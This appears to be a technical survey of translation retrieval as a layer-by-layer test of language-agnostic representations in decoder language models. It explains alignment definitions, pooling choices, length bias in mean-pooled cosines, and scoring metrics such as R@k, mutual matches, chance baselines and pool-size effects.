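# Layer-by-layer translation retrieval as a test of language-agnostic representations in decoder language models

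## What the test asks, and where it came from

Translation retrieval tests whether a language model represents sentences with the same meaning similarly when they are in different languages. For example, a researcher might put the Swahili translation of "The museum closes early on Sundays" in a pool with ninety-nine unrelated Swahili sentences. The model processes the English sentence and each Swahili sentence separately. Each of its layers (the successive processing steps between input and output) turns a sentence into numbers, from which the researcher makes a single vector, or list of numbers. At each layer, the researcher then finds the Swahili vector closest to the English one. The model passes at that layer if this vector belongs to the translation. The researcher repeats the test with many sentences to find which layers, if any, have a high success rate.

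Guessing at random from a hundred sentences would succeed 1% of the time. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) used that many sentences per language from FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences with human-checked translations into about 200 languages.

Most large language models learn mainly from English text, yet many can answer questions in languages that make up a small share of that text. Interest in the test comes from trying to explain this. One possible explanation is that somewhere inside the model, a Swahili sentence and its English translation have nearly the same representation, so whatever the model learned to do with the English version also works for the Swahili one. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) call this similarity cross-lingual alignment in their survey, *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*. Cross-lingual transfer is when a model uses an ability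 in one language that it learned mainly in another. Retrieval tests for alignment directly, without training the model further or giving it a task to solve.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, which every layer revises. The token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) examines Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. In this model, a ten-token sentence has ten such vectors at each layer.

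Most current language models are decoders: they read from left to right and predict the next token. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, write the revision that layer $\lambda$ makes to the token at position $m$ as

$$h_m^{\lambda} = h_m^{\lambda-1} + f_\lambda\left(h_1^{\lambda-1}, \dots, h_m^{\lambda-1}\right)$$

The new hidden state is the old one plus a correction, which the function $f_\lambda$ computes in two steps. An attention step draws in information from other tokens, and a small network then processes the result. The list in the brackets stops at $m$ because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first word of the museum sentence therefore has the same hidden state however the sentence continues, while the last word's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) point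 out in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* that later tokens therefore carry more information. This complicates making the single sentence vector used for retrieval. The simplest method is to average the hidden states of all the sentence's tokens.

After the final layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

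To decide which of two sentence vectors is closer to a third, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products; the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The retrieval test uses these values only to rank candidates because, as Liu and Niehues (2025) explain in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the translation's exact distance from the query matters less if it ranks ahead of all the other candidates.

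### Three meanings of "language-agnostic"

Calling a layer language-agnostic because translations match well there is ambiguous. The term can mean at least three things, which place quite different requirements on a model.

The least demanding is weak alignment: a sentence is nearer to its translation than to any other sentence in the translation's language. If $u_i$ is the vector of an English sentence, $v_i$ that of its Swahili translation and $s$ the similarity between two vectors, then Hämmerl and colleagues write the condition as

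$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, v_j)$$

Strong alignment asks in addition that the translation beat every unrelated sentence in the query's own language:

$$s(u_i, v_i) > \max_{j \neq i} s(u_i, u_j)$$

Suppose the museum sentence has a cosine of 0.62 with its Swahili translation, at most 0.55 with the other Swahili sentences, and 0.80 with an English sentence about the price of copper. Weak alignment holds for this pair, but strong alignment fails. In a plot of the vectors, the English and Swahili sentences would form two separate clusters with similar internal layouts.

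Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *LAReQA*, drew this distinction because it matters for search. Their example is a Thai speaker who asks whether a library has private meeting rooms, when the only answer is in an Arabic review. A search system with weak alignment would rank irrelevant Thai text above that review. Their benchmark pools candidate answers in up to eleven languages and gives a score of 1 to a model that ranks all the correct answers first, whatever their language. They trained several versions of multilingual BERT (mBERT), an earlier kind of language model, to match questions with answers. A version trained only on English scored 0.29. Training on all eleven languages, with each question and its answer in the same language, lowered the score to 0.23. The wrong answers in each training batch were often in other languages, which rewarded the model for ranking answers in the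 question's language higher. When the researchers let question and answer differ in language, the score rose to 0.66. But that version did worse than others at finding answers in the question's own language, so strong alignment is not just a greater degree of weak alignment.

The third meaning is stricter still and requires that the vector hold no readable trace of the language. The test uses a classifier, a small program trained to identify a sentence's language from its vector, and the model qualifies if the classifier fails. A model could have strong alignment and still not qualify. If one of a vector's 2,048 numbers were always slightly positive for English and slightly negative for Swahili, the cosines would hardly change, but a classifier could identify the language from that number without error. A classifier's failure is also weak evidence on its own, because a model that gave every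 sentence the same vector would make any classifier fail but would match no translations. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the absence of language traces as a special case of strong alignment.

Real models are far from this standard. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) trained a classifier on mBERT's averaged vectors for 73 languages. At the best layer, it identified the correct language 96% of the time, compared with just under 92% on the same data for fastText, a purpose-built language identifier. Martins and Dunn likewise found the language easy to recover at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the trace entirely is probably undesirable, because a model that generates text needs information about which language to write in. Hämmerl and colleagues warn that very strong alignment can lead to output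 in the wrong language.

The usual retrieval test measures only weak alignment. In the Swahili example, every candidate is in Swahili, so the English sentence about copper cannot be retrieved. Roy and colleagues raised this objection to BUCC and Tatoeba, the two standard collections of their time, which both use a candidate pool in a single language. The objection applies equally to MEXA, which Ravisankar and colleagues class as a measure of weak alignment. They add a stricter score with same-language distractors, which are wrong candidates that compete with the translation. The term "weak alignment" is also not used consistently. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses it for a graded property, in which similarity rises as meanings become more closely related, even if no exact translation exists.

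### The test in the encoder era

The layer-by-layer version of the test predates today's chat models. It was first used on encoders, which process a whole text at once, with context from both sides of each token, and produce vectors for other programs to use. The best-known multilingual encoder was mBERT, which has 12 layers and was trained largely to predict hidden words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training did not indicate which sentences were translations of each other.

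Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fed the model 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences that were translations of each other. At each layer, they averaged each sentence's token vectors and calculated the average difference between the English and German sentence vectors. They then shifted each English vector by that difference and looked for the nearest German one. It was the correct translation more than half the time at all but the bottom layers. The shift makes matching considerably easier because it removes the average difference between the two languages. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers. The researchers tentatively suggested that a model has to bring back language-specific information there to fill in the missing word.

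A year later, *XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) included translation matching in a benchmark of nine tasks in 40 languages, with two retrieval tasks built on BUCC and Tatoeba. An appendix compares mBERT's layers on BUCC without any shift. The table gives some of the results for matching English with four other languages. The F1 score, out of 100 here, combines the share of true pairs that the method finds with the share of its proposed pairs that are true.

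| Source of the sentence vector | German | French | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker token at the start of the input, last layer | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Layers 1–4, averages joined end to end | 7.0 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Layer 6, average | 51.3 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| Layer 7, average | 62.5 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| Layer 8, average | 64.3 | 62.5 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Layers 9–12, averages joined end to end | 54.0 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 43.1 |

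Hu and colleagues concluded that the middle layers, around 6 to 8, match translations best. Layer 6 is the weakest of the three, about 13 to 15 points behind layer 8 in Russian and German, so the peak lies a little past the halfway point. The vector of the marker token that mBERT puts in front of every input was nearly useless for finding translations, even though programmers commonly used it as a summary of the whole text. Hu and colleagues guess that this vector is too abstract and loses the detail of individual words.

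Accuracy on the benchmark also varied widely between languages. On Tatoeba, with up to 1,000 sentence pairs per language, mBERT matched 77.2% of German sentences to the correct translation, compared with 11.5% of Swahili ones. At the time, Wikipedia had 2.37 million articles in German and about 50,000 in Swahili. Across languages, the correlation between mBERT's Tatoeba accuracy and the number of Wikipedia articles was 0.68.

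In *Cross-lingual Retrieval for Iterative Self-Supervised Training* (CRISS), Tran, Tang and colleagues (2020) wanted to find translated sentences in bulk and train a translation system on them. They started with mBART, which has an encoder that reads a text and a separate decoder that writes one. It had been trained to restore damaged text in 25 languages, without translations. They took 2,253 sentences from TED talks, each available in 15 languages, averaged the encoder's output vectors for each sentence, and counted how often the nearest sentence in the target language was the translation. Accuracy averaged 57%, compared with 0.04% for guessing. It was 58% even for Korean and Romanian, which share neither a script nor a language family.

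Tran and colleagues called these vectors language-agnostic, but by the definitions above their results showed only weak alignment, because each search covered one target language at a time. They measured accuracy only at the encoder's output, so they have no layer-by-layer results. Further training on 223,000 Japanese–English sentence pairs raised accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points across all the language pairs, including those with neither Japanese nor English.

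### What changed with decoder models

Al Ali and colleagues note that methods from the encoder era carry over to decoder language models with little modification, though few papers have yet applied them there. The procedure does carry over easily, but it is hard to know where in the model to look.

mBART has a boundary between reading and writing, and the encoder's output is the natural place to test. A decoder model has no such boundary: the same stack of layers takes in the sentence and prepares the next word. Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that there is no one obvious point in it where alignment should be greatest.

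The last layer is an especially poor place to look for language-agnostic representations, because its hidden state is used only to predict the next token. After "The museum closes early on", the prediction should be an English word, and after the Swahili equivalent it should be a Swahili one. If the two vectors were identical, the predictions would be too, and one would be in the wrong language. The late drop that Pires and colleagues saw in mBERT may have had a similar cause, but in a decoder, next-token prediction requires some separation between languages at the last layer.

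Next-token prediction also doesn't train any position to represent a whole sentence. The same is true of some encoders' training. mBERT was trained to use the marker token's vector to predict whether one sentence followed another, but XLM-R, a later and generally stronger encoder, dropped this task, as Libovický and colleagues observe. Given the marker token's performance on BUCC, dropping the task may have done little harm. In a decoder, a marker token at the start of the input could not represent the sentence, because its vector cannot depend on the tokens that follow.

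The comparison of layers, which appeared only in an appendix of XTREME, is now the main part of the test. Liu and Niehues ran it on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open decoder models, and found the highest accuracy in the middle layers. mBERT's 2020 score of 11.5% for Swahili on Tatoeba is a poor guide to how a current model would do with the museum sentence. mBERT has fewer than 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), while the models Liu and Niehues tested have seven or eight billion. The candidate pools and scoring rules were also different.

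## Turning a sentence into one vector per layer

Before comparing sentences, the researcher has to combine each sentence's hidden states into one vector per layer, which is called pooling. A decoder's training doesn't determine how to do this, and the retrieval score can depend heavily on the choice. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, the success rate on the same sentences ranged from 10% to 86% depending on how the researchers made the vectors.

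### Averages and last tokens

The plain mean gives every token equal weight. This suits an encoder such as mBERT, but in a decoder each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The mean therefore favours the opening words, as Kargaran and colleagues point out. Suppose two English candidates for a Swahili query begin with "The museum". If each word is one token, the first two hidden states of these candidates are identical at every layer. In "The museum closes early on Sundays", those two states make up a third of the average, although they contain no information about closing times.

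Last-token pooling keeps just the final hidden state, the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. But predicting the next token may not require much of the sentence's meaning, and the final token is often just a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares last-token and mean pooling for a different purpose, computing a vector that steers a model towards a given language. Mean pooling worked better, which the paper attributes to the last token's sensitivity to punctuation and position. This is only indirect evidence about retrieval, since a vector that captures a sentence's language well may not capture its meaning well.

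Long sentences are another difficulty. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes the last token as a bottleneck because everything the model has read must fit into one hidden state. On a test of judging whether texts have similar meanings, last-token vectors performed much worse as the texts grew longer.

The position-weighted mean is a compromise. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed it for search with decoder models. Each token's weight is its position divided by the sum of all positions:

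$$e = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t h_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + T}$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $e$ is the sentence vector. In a four-token sentence the positions add up to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each token can affect its own hidden state and the later ones, so adding up the weights of those states for each token shows what this weighting changes.

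| Token | Plain mean | Position-weighted mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weighted mean reduces the bias towards opening words without relying on a single hidden state. However, the table shows only where a token could have an effect, and that effect may fade over the following tokens. The weights also don't account for grammar. The museum sentence ends with "Sundays" in English, but a Japanese translation would normally end with the verb for "closes", so the largest weights would fall on different parts of the meaning.

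Muennighoff found that the weighted mean beat both the plain mean and the last token in a model with 125 million parameters, and that its lead over the plain mean grew in a model ten times larger. But these models had extra training on pairs of English sentences to make their vectors useful for comparing texts. Without that training, decoders did much worse than encoders. The retrieval test uses hidden states from models without this extra training, so Muennighoff's ranking of the methods may not carry over.

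Comparisons of pooling methods on untrained hidden states don't consistently favour one method. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which pools the hidden states of colour descriptions, reports that last-token results can be unstable and vary between models. Mean pooling gave much the same results as max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across tokens.

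Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, compared the plain mean with the last token in four decoder models with about three to five billion parameters. The sentences described 40 properties, such as being hot, in five languages. Godoy Ortiz checked at each layer whether sentences about the same property were closest together, sentences about related properties were farther apart, and unrelated sentences were farthest apart. After Godoy Ortiz removed a few directions that dominate the vectors, this order held with the mean at 76% of layers in Qwen 2.5, 59% in Llama 3.2, 21% in Pythia and 19% in Gemma 4. With the last token, it held at 37% to 55% of layers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma and at none in Pythia, so the last token did better than the mean only in Gemma.

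In the same study, Godoy Ortiz measured how tightly different wordings of a phrase cluster as the model reads through them. The clusters tightened over the later words but hardly changed at the final full stop. Godoy Ortiz cautions that several explanations fit this result and that the full stop's hidden state still draws on everything before it, so the result doesn't show that the full stop adds nothing.

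### Memorised Bible verses

Kargaran and colleagues compared the position-weighted mean with the last token in nine models. They used 100 FLORES sentences and 103 Bible verses per language, scored how well each language's sentences matched their English translations, and averaged the scores over all layers. They then correlated these scores with each model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests in the same languages. With FLORES text, the average correlation was 0.930 for both methods. With Bible text, it was 0.878 for the weighted mean and 0.773 for the last token.

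Their explanation is that models have memorised the Bible, especially in English. They searched Dolma 1.7, an open collection of training text, and found that exact Bible sentences appeared in 92 times as many documents as FLORES sentences. After "In the beginning God created the heaven and the earth", a model that has memorised the text can predict that the next verse starts with "And the earth". The hidden state at the full stop may then reflect the coming verse more than the meaning of the one just read. If the model has not memorised the translation, the translation's final hidden state would be different, and the two would match poorly. The weighted mean limits this effect, because the last token of a 20-token verse gets less than 10% of the weight.

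The results for individual models give this explanation some support. With Bible text, switching from the weighted mean to the last token lowered the correlation for a test of general knowledge from 0.925 to 0.883 in Llama 2 7B, but from 0.910 to 0.607 in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 trained on several times as much text, so it had more opportunity to memorise verses.

OLMo 1.7 fits the explanation less well. It was trained on Dolma, so the document count applies to it directly, yet its average correlation over the three tests was 0.80 with both the last token and the weighted mean. On Belebele, the reading comprehension test, the correlation was much higher with the last token (0.887) than with the weighted mean (0.741). But OLMo is a poor test case because with the weighted mean it matched only about 1% of verses, averaged over layers and languages, so its correlations depend on very small differences.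 The document count shows that verses are common in training text, which makes memorisation likely but does not prove it.

### Asking for one word

Another approach is to put the sentence into a template such as *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:* and take the last token's hidden state. A good next word would sum up the sentence, so this hidden state should contain much of its meaning. Every input also ends with the same template text, so the sentence's own final punctuation matters less.

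In *Representational Isomorphism and Alignment of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2024) tried the template on Llama 2 7B. They took last-layer vectors for about 2,000 FLORES sentences in English, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, German and Spanish, and counted how often a sentence's translation was among the five nearest candidates. The average success rate was 10% without a template, 25% with a template in the same language as the sentence, and 86% with an English template for every language. Between English and Japanese, the rate rose from 3% or 4% with same-language templates to 88% or 95% with the English one, depending on the direction.

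The 86% is hard to interpret as a measure of alignment. After an English template, the natural next word is English, whatever the language of the sentence, so at the last layer the test is close to comparing the English words the model would use to sum up the two sentences. A high score shows that the model can get from a Japanese sentence to its meaning in English when the prompt calls for it, which it might not do when it is only reading the sentence. Al Ali and colleagues object to the English template because it builds alignment with English into the vectors. When they used alignment scores to predict how well models sort texts by topic, the English template gave the best predictions for Qwen3. They think this is probably because the sorting task also had English instructions.

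Translating the template avoids the bias but requires a good translation into every language. It also brings back the problem of the last layer, where the predicted words are in different languages. Languages can score low in this setting and still have related representations. Wu and colleagues calculated a rotation for each pair of languages from a separate set of translations, and applied it to one language's vectors before searching. This raised the success rate with translated templates from 25% to 71%, so the sentences had similar arrangements in different orientations. With the English template, the rotation added only four percentage points. They suggest that the English template already has much of the same effect because it moves all the sentences into a shared English space. Whether models use such a space without an English prompt is a separate dispute.

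Al Ali and colleagues designed a few-shot method that needs no instructions. They give the model five short descriptions from Wikidata, an open database, each followed by the name of the thing described. In English, for example, "third planet from the Sun in the Solar System" is followed by "Earth", and "permanent cessation of vital functions" by "death". The sentence being tested comes sixth, in place of a description, and they take the hidden state just before the model would write a name. The examples are in the same language as the sentence, so the prompt contains English only when the sentence is English.

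This method has its own weaknesses. Wikidata's descriptions vary in quality, and the five examples may be about different things in different languages, so part of the difference between two sentence vectors could come from the examples. Many sentences also don't describe anything with a name, so it isn't obvious what the model should predict after a sentence like "The museum closes early on Sundays."

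Al Ali and colleagues compared all five methods on 44 languages. For each language, they calculated retrieval accuracy with English at every layer and kept the highest value. The table shows the correlation across languages between these values and accuracy on Belebele. "Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.

| Sentence vector | Qwen3 14B base | Qwen3 14B instruct | Gemma 3 12B base | Gemma 3 12B instruct | Ministral 3 14B base |
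|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.893 | 0.864 | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.937 |
| Last token | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.599 | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Position-weighted mean | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.955 |
| English template | 0.854 | 0.819 | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| Few-shot examples | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.954 |

The weighted mean is first or second in four of the five columns but well behind in the instruct version of Gemma. The few-shot method does best there and worst in Gemma's base version. Al Ali and colleagues found that no method always came first across all their tasks and scores, but the weighted mean won most often, and they recommend it. The weighted mean is a sensible default for predicting performance. Its wins are weaker evidence that it represents sentences best, because a vector could reflect a sentence's meaning poorly and still produce scores that rise and fall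 with a model's ability in each language.

### How length distorts an average

Averaging also makes the cosine depend on how many tokens a sentence has. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, trace this to anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's hidden states to point in similar directions whatever the text. They treat each hidden state as a shared vector $\mu$, the same for every token, plus random noise:

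$$h_i = \mu + \sigma \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random vector of $d$ numbers that differs from token to token. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged but partly cancels the noise, reducing its expected squared length from $\sigma^2 d$ to $\sigma^2 d / n$. The average of a long sentence therefore lies closer to $\mu$ than that of a short one.

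Now take two unrelated sentences with $m$ and $n$ tokens. Their noise is independent and contributes nothing to the dot product on average, which leaves $\|\mu\|^2$. The squared lengths of the two averages are about $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 d/m$ and $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 d/n$. If $r = \sigma^2 d / \|\mu\|^2$ stands for the noise relative to the shared part, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/m}\,\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

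The expected cosine between two unrelated sentences rises with the length of each. With $r = 10$ and a 20-token query, it is 0.67 for an unrelated candidate of 20 tokens and 0.73 for one of 40 tokens.

In a retrieval test, the query's length doesn't affect the ranking, because the factor containing $m$ is the same for every candidate. The factor containing $n$ differs between candidates and favours long ones. Suppose the correct translation has 20 tokens, and its shared meaning with the query raises its cosine from 0.67 to 0.71. It would rank ahead of a typical unrelated sentence of 20 tokens but behind a typical unrelated sentence of 40. The same long sentence could also outrank the correct translations of many other queries, becoming what researchers call a hub.

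Differences in token count between languages affect retrieval less than they affect raw cosines. Mitra and Kumar cite earlier work showing that a sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. If every Swahili candidate had twice as many tokens as its English counterpart, the formula would give all of them higher cosines, and Swahili would look closer to English than it is. Retrieval compares the Swahili candidates only with one another, so most of this increase cancels out, but the effect of length differences among the candidates remains.

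The size of the effect in real models is uncertain. When $r$ is 10, two single tokens have an expected cosine of only 0.09, but Mitra and Kumar note that the cosine between two hidden states often exceeds 0.5, which would put $r$ below 1. With $r = 1$, the two unrelated candidates would have cosines of 0.95 and 0.96. This gap is much smaller, but it could still change a ranking if the translation's lead were equally small. Mitra and Kumar describe a larger $r$ as stronger anisotropy, but by their definition it means weaker anisotropy, because $r$ falls as the shared vector grows. The formula also assumes that a sentence's tokens are independent draws. Real tokens share a topic and a context, so their differences from $\mu$ cancel out less completely.

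Mitra and Kumar tested the prediction on Mistral 7B with 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs. They averaged each sentence's hidden states, calculated the cosine between translations over the middle layers, and compared it with the ratio of the shorter sentence's token count to the longer one's. The ratio accounted for 23% of the variance in cosine for French and 33% for German. They did not test retrieval, so these figures don't show how many rankings would change. Length also may not cause the whole relationship. A translation that is much longer or shorter than the original may be a looser one, and the difference in meaning would lower the cosine.

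To rule out such explanations, they repeated the analysis with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tokens without averaging them first. Length then explained less than 1% of the variation. But CKA was computed only on tokens that appeared in both sentences. Its average was also 0.9997 out of a maximum of 1, which left very little variation to explain.

The position-weighted mean has the same problem. Under the same assumptions, its noise cancels about as much as in a plain mean over three quarters as many tokens. The two unrelated candidates in the example with $r = 10$ would have cosines of 0.61 and 0.68, so the longer one's advantage is slightly larger than with the plain mean. Length can also affect the last token's vector, although the formula doesn't apply there because nothing is averaged. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Mitra and Kumar found that caption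 length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when they used the final token and less than 1% when they used the mean.

One remedy is to make the candidates similar in length. Mitra and Kumar recommend reporting token counts and repeating comparisons on sentences of matched length. In a second experiment, on how hidden states change as a phrase becomes more specific, Godoy Ortiz adjusted the sentences by hand until their token counts were nearly equal. Some of the sentences came out awkward, but Godoy Ortiz accepted this because differences in length would have distorted every distance in the experiment.

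## Scoring the matches: retrieval-at-k, mutual matches and chance

Once every sentence has a vector at a given layer, the researcher computes the cosine between each English sentence and each Swahili one. For $n$ sentence pairs, the results fill a grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, called the similarity matrix. Its entry $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between English sentence $i$ and Swahili sentence $j$, so the translations lie on the diagonal. The common scores all compare the diagonal entries with the rest. This invented matrix has four pairs:

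| | Swahili 1 | Swahili 2 | Swahili 3 | Swahili 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| English 2 | 0.72 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| English 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.74 |
| English 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | **0.88** |

### One-way and mutual scores

Each row holds one English query and its four candidates. The rank of the translation is one plus the number of distractors with a higher cosine. Retrieval-at-k is the share of queries whose translation ranks $k$ or better:

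$$\text{R@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\text{rank}_i \le k)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the translation comes first in rows 1, 3 and 4. In row 2 it comes second, because Swahili 4 has a cosine of 0.86 and the translation has only 0.80. R@1 is therefore 3/4 and R@2 is 4/4.

If we read down the columns instead, the Swahili sentences are the queries. Each diagonal entry is the largest in its column, so R@1 in this direction is 4/4. The two directions differ because Swahili 4 is close to every English sentence. English 2 therefore retrieves Swahili 4 instead of its own translation, but Swahili 4 still retrieves English 4 correctly.

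Some researchers average the two directions, which gives 0.875 here. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, did this for small decoders that they trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. Kargaran and colleagues' MEXA instead requires each pair to succeed in both directions at once:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{c_{ij}, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

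A pair counts only if its cosine is the largest in both its row and its column. Pair 2 fails, so the mutual match score is 3/4. Ties do not count, so a model that gave every sentence the same vector would score zero.

The mutual score can't be higher than the lower of the two R@1 values. If each direction succeeds for 60% of pairs, the mutual score could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many pairs fail in both directions. In practice the gap may be small. When Rooryck and colleagues trained models on text that mixed English, Dutch and Chinese, average R@1 at the best layer was 91% for English–Dutch and 68% for English–Chinese. The highest mutual scores at any layer were 87% and 61%. Part of this gap may come from a correction for hubs that they applied to R@1.

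### What a larger k shows

A higher $k$ gives credit for near misses. If R@1 is 0.40 and R@5 is 0.85, the model usually places the translation close to the query but often places something else slightly closer. If R@5 is only 0.45, most failures are not near misses.

R@5 counts a correct translation ranked fifth the same as one ranked first. If a pool has five Swahili sentences about museum opening hours, a model that represents the topic but not whether the museum closes early or late could get a perfect R@5 on all five. The 86% that Wu and colleagues got with an English template was an R@5, so it isn't comparable with the R@1 figures in other studies.

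Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does not require choosing a single cut-off. It averages $1/\text{rank}_i$ over the queries, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. The example's MRR is $(1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875$. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports both R@1 and MRR for a related task, matching descriptions of people with suitable instructions across Indian languages. The best model had an R@1 of 20.7% and an MRR of 0.267, counting only the top ten places. First places account for 0.207 of that MRR, which leaves 0.060 for places two to ten. Each query in those places earns at most 0.5, so at least 12% of queries were near misses, which R@1 alone would not show.

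### Chance levels

If the $n$ candidates were in random order, the translation would be among the first $k$ with probability $k/n$. With 100 candidates, chance is 1% for R@1 and 5% for R@5. In the four-sentence example, chance is 50% for R@2, so a perfect score on four queries is weak evidence.

For a mutual match, the diagonal entry has to be the largest in both its row and its column. The row and column contain $2n - 1$ entries in total, so the probability of a match by chance is $1/(2n-1)$, or about 0.5% for 100 pairs. This chance rate matters most for models with very low scores. For example, OLMo's match rate of about 1% on the Bible verses is a little over one verse per language, while chance would give half a verse.

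Kargaran and colleagues use the chance level to argue that 100 sentences are enough. They imagine a matrix of independent random numbers and treat the 100 pairs as separate draws, each with a 1 in 199 chance of a match. The probability of five or more matches, a score of at least 0.05, is then 0.00016.

This calculation makes the test look better than it is, because real cosines are not independent. Entries in the same column share a Swahili vector, and entries in the same row share an English vector. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which concerns similarity between different models, recommends a baseline that keeps this structure. The researcher leaves the vectors unchanged, shuffles the sentence pairings, and recalculates the score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores the same vectors produce when sentences are paired at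 random.

A matrix entry that is the largest in both its row and its column has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on the diagonal after a shuffle. A matrix of independent numbers has about 50 such entries, so shuffling gives half a mutual match on average. A matrix from a well-aligned model can have nearly 100, because almost every sentence has a clear best partner. In this worst case, shuffling gives one mutual match on average, and the probability of five or more is 0.0037, about 23 times the published figure.

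A score of 0.05 is still unlikely to occur by chance for one language at one layer. But a survey of 116 languages in a 32-layer model produces 3,712 scores. Even with the published probability of 0.00016, about 0.6 of these scores would reach 0.05 by chance on average.

Shuffling assumes that any pairing would be equally likely if the model's representations carried no information about the text. Gröger and colleagues warn that this fails when the samples come in groups. Suppose a collection takes three sentences from each of 33 articles, and a model's representations distinguish the articles but not the sentences within each one. R@1 would be about 33% and the mutual score about 20%, both far above the chance levels for 99 sentences. To test whether individual sentences match, the researcher would have to shuffle only within articles.

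### Why pool size matters

Subtracting the chance level does not make scores from different pools comparable. Each extra candidate is another opportunity for a distractor to beat the translation. If every distractor does so independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{R@1} = (1-p)^{n-1}$$

With $p = 0.001$, R@1 is 0.96 with the 40 candidates Godoy Ortiz used, 0.91 with the 100 Kargaran and colleagues used, and 0.37 with the 997 Liu and Niehues used. The same vectors could therefore look almost perfectly aligned in one study and poorly aligned in another. Chance accuracy falls only from 2.5% to 0.1% over this range, so it explains very little of the difference.

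*Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020) describes a test on a much larger pool of 11.3 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. By the formula, an R@1 of 0.9 on that pool would require $p$ to be about one in a hundred million.

But $p$ varies from query to query. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, work out the general case for tasks such as recognising a face among many. Let $u$ be the probability that a randomly chosen distractor scores below the right answer for a given query. The expected accuracy with $n$ candidates is the average of $u^{n-1}$ over all queries. A single score doesn't determine how $u$ is distributed, so we can't reliably extrapolate from it to a larger pool. Suppose R@1 is 0.91 with 100 candidates. If $p$ is the same for every query, as above, the score falls to 0.37 with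 997 candidates. If 91% of the queries never fail and the other 9% always fail, it stays at 0.91. Any other distribution of $u$ gives a score between these two.

If a study records the rank of each translation, readers can convert its R@1 to the value expected for a smaller pool. A translation that ranks second among 997 candidates has one distractor scoring above it. A random pool of 100 that includes the translation will leave out that distractor 90% of the time, so the query counts as 0.90 of a success. A translation in tenth place counts as 0.39, because all nine distractors above it must be absent. Averaging these values over all queries gives the expected R@1 for 100 candidates. This method, from Zheng and colleagues, requires that a candidate's score not depend on which others are in the pool. Plain cosine meets this condition, but margin scoring does not, because it adjusts each cosine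 for how close the neighbouring candidates are.

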